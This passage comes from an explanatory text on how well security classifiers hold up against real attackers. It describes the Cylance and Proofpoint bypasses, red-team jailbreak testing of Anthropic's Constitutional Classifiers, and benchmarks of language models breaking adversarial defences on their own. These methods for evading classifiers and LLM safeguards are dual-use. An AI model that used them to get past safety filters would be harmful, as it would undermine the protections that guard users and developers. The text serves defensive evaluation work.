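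| Changes | They added attributes of harmless files | They chose wording that the substitute rated well |
| Resulting errors | Malware passed as harmless | Malicious emails passed as legitimate |

The feedback in both cases gave much more information than a label. The Cylance researchers had the product and had read the company's public talks and patent applications. They discovered a second model whose favourable verdict could override the main classifier's. They could get that verdict by adding content to the malware without rewriting it, which made the constraint easy to satisfy. Making the main classifier monotonic, so that additions could never lower its malicious score, would not have helped while the second model could still override it.

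Cylance began distributing a patch on 21 July 2019. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that it was unclear whether the patch would stop similar easy methods. It advised customers to check files at several points, such as the email server and the web proxy, so that one mistaken verdict wouldn't be enough to let a malicious file through.

The Proofpoint exercise resembles the substitute attacks described earlier. The researchers used their substitute to learn which words influenced the score, and the emails they then wrote also got good scores from the real filter. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, traces the work to a 2019 conference talk. MITRE says only that there were "many" test emails and gives no success rate for either product. The cases show that the procedure can work on commercial systems, but without these figures an evaluator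 can't use them to choose a probe budget or predict an error rate.

Cases with real criminals look different. ATLAS describes a man who used forged identity documents and photographs of himself in wigs to apply for unemployment benefits in California. The identity service matched his selfies to the photographs on the documents. He filed at least 180 fraudulent claims, dozens of which succeeded, and received at least $3.4 million. He didn't need a substitute model, because the photographs on the documents were of him, so a face matcher could work correctly and still let the fraud through.

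ATLAS also grades each technique by maturity. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. An evaluator can use these grades to decide what to simulate first, though a technique that leaves no trace may never be graded "realized" even if attackers use it.

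### Classifiers that guard language models

Some of the largest tests with human attackers come from work on large language models (LLMs), which write text in answer to a user's request. Developers of LLMs use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets forbidden help from an LLM, and a *universal* jailbreak works for most forbidden questions in an area.

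*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that the AI company Anthropic trained on examples a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens requests and another screens answers. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak that, for most of the test questions, drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

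That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one increased refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the early version, however, and the paper's evidence for the later version's resistance comes from automated tests. In a public test soon afterwards, a few participants got past the later defences.

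The test also needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. A grader requires each answer to cover a minimum number of topics from a list of relevant ones. It also considers whether the answer uses the ideas correctly, goes into technical depth and offers concrete steps. This serves the same purpose as checking that altered malware still works, since an answer that evades the classifier but helps nobody is weak evidence of danger. If the required number of topics is too high, an answer that gives substantial partial help may count as a failed attack.

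Testers who find no universal jailbreaks may still have missed some. If testers find them at random at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one is consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours. A public service could face 1,000 hours of attack in a day. Attackers also vary greatly in skill, so an hour of an expert's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a beginner's.

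*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the 2025 system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computing power check all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of the paper's own baseline, which isn't the 2025 system. The paper reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks during more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

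HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, supported the testers. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. Outside testers make the result more credible, but the developer still chose what to publish. The workload problem from the earlier section on slowdowns may also apply to the two-stage design, because an attacker could try to send many borderline requests to the stage that needs more computation.

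These tests can overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. A tester may be allowed to keep their account after a hundred blocked requests, when a real attacker would lose it. But a tester may also stop when the reward no longer justifies the work, while a determined attacker may have more to gain than that reward.

### Automating the attacker's work

Expert time may become less of an obstacle if AI systems can do the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against altered inputs without human help. The task resembles researchers' checks of each other's defences, which involve understanding someone else's code and adapting an attack to it.

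The benchmark contains real research code and simpler versions written as exercises. The table gives the share of defences that each system broke.

| System | Exercises | Real research code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers' main agent | 75% | 13% |
| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

An evaluator who used only the exercises would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order. Both systems also succeeded far less often on real code than on the exercises. The results date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so 21 per cent is a poor estimate of what an automated attacker can do today.

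Human experts had set a high standard in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), getting around seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. Many of those defences had seemed strong because they disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow, but inputs that could evade them still existed. The researchers developed three techniques for attacking such defences. Their results can be compared only roughly with those of the automated systems, because the two sets of defences differ.

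An attacker who breaks a published defence this way usually has its code and weights. Attackers can learn much less about a spam filter on somebody else's server, so success against academic defences doesn't directly imply success against the filter. Automation would still make a difference in the MLSEC competition, where attackers were limited mainly by time. An evaluator who rules out an attack because it takes an expert two weeks should check whether a program could now do part of that work.

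### Common flaws in evaluations

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The two most relevant to the gap between simulated and real attackers are testing only in the laboratory and using an unsuitable threat model, meaning a wrong or missing description of the attacker. Each affected more than half of the papers.

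Laboratory tests can miss problems in how researchers collected the data. Arp and colleagues give the example of Android malware, where harmless apps often come from Google's store and malicious ones from elsewhere. A classifier trained on such a collection can learn to recognise the store instead of the malware. It would score well in the laboratory, but an attacker might evade it by copying a trace of the store into a malicious app.

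A threat model can be wrong because it ignores that attackers adapt, as when a designer tests a detector only on old attacks. It can also give the attacker access that no outsider has. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use the same standard labels for attackers with different knowledge and resources. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, and a "black-box" attacker may have no similar data or may have complete models trained for the same task.

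Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that each new attack seems to beat its predecessors, but the comparisons use different settings and allow different numbers of calls to the model. An attack given 1,000 calls may look better than one given 100 only because it had longer to search. An evaluator who relies on such a comparison may therefore test with a weak attack.

### Two readings of the gap

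The absence of sophisticated attacks from the records has two plausible explanations. The first is that attackers don't need them. A criminal who can get a phishing page through by blurring a logo gains little from training a substitute model. One practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues argues that optimising an evasive input takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature. If so, defenders should deal with simple changes first, and a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having.

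The second is that sophisticated attacks happen but nobody recognises them. An input optimised to look legitimate is less likely to reach a human expert than a clumsy one. Even an expert who finds it may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. Some of the pages Ji and colleagues found had features close to those of legitimate sites, which could have come from an optimisation program, trial and error, or just good imitation.

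The direct evidence favours the first reading for phishing and fraud, where investigators have found many simple attacks that worked. The evidence is much weaker for targeted intrusions, which are rarer and which victims have reasons to keep private. Both readings can be true if most attackers use simple methods while a few use better ones against valuable targets. If defenders block the simple methods, more attackers will have a reason to try something else.

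A defender can look for missed attacks by having experts check a random sample of the inputs that the classifier confidently accepted, instead of checking only the doubtful ones. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If one accepted page in 10,000 is an evasion, the experts have to check about 30,000 pages for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The defender can reduce the work by tracing known harm, such as stolen passwords or fraudulent payments, back to the pages and emails that the classifier let through.
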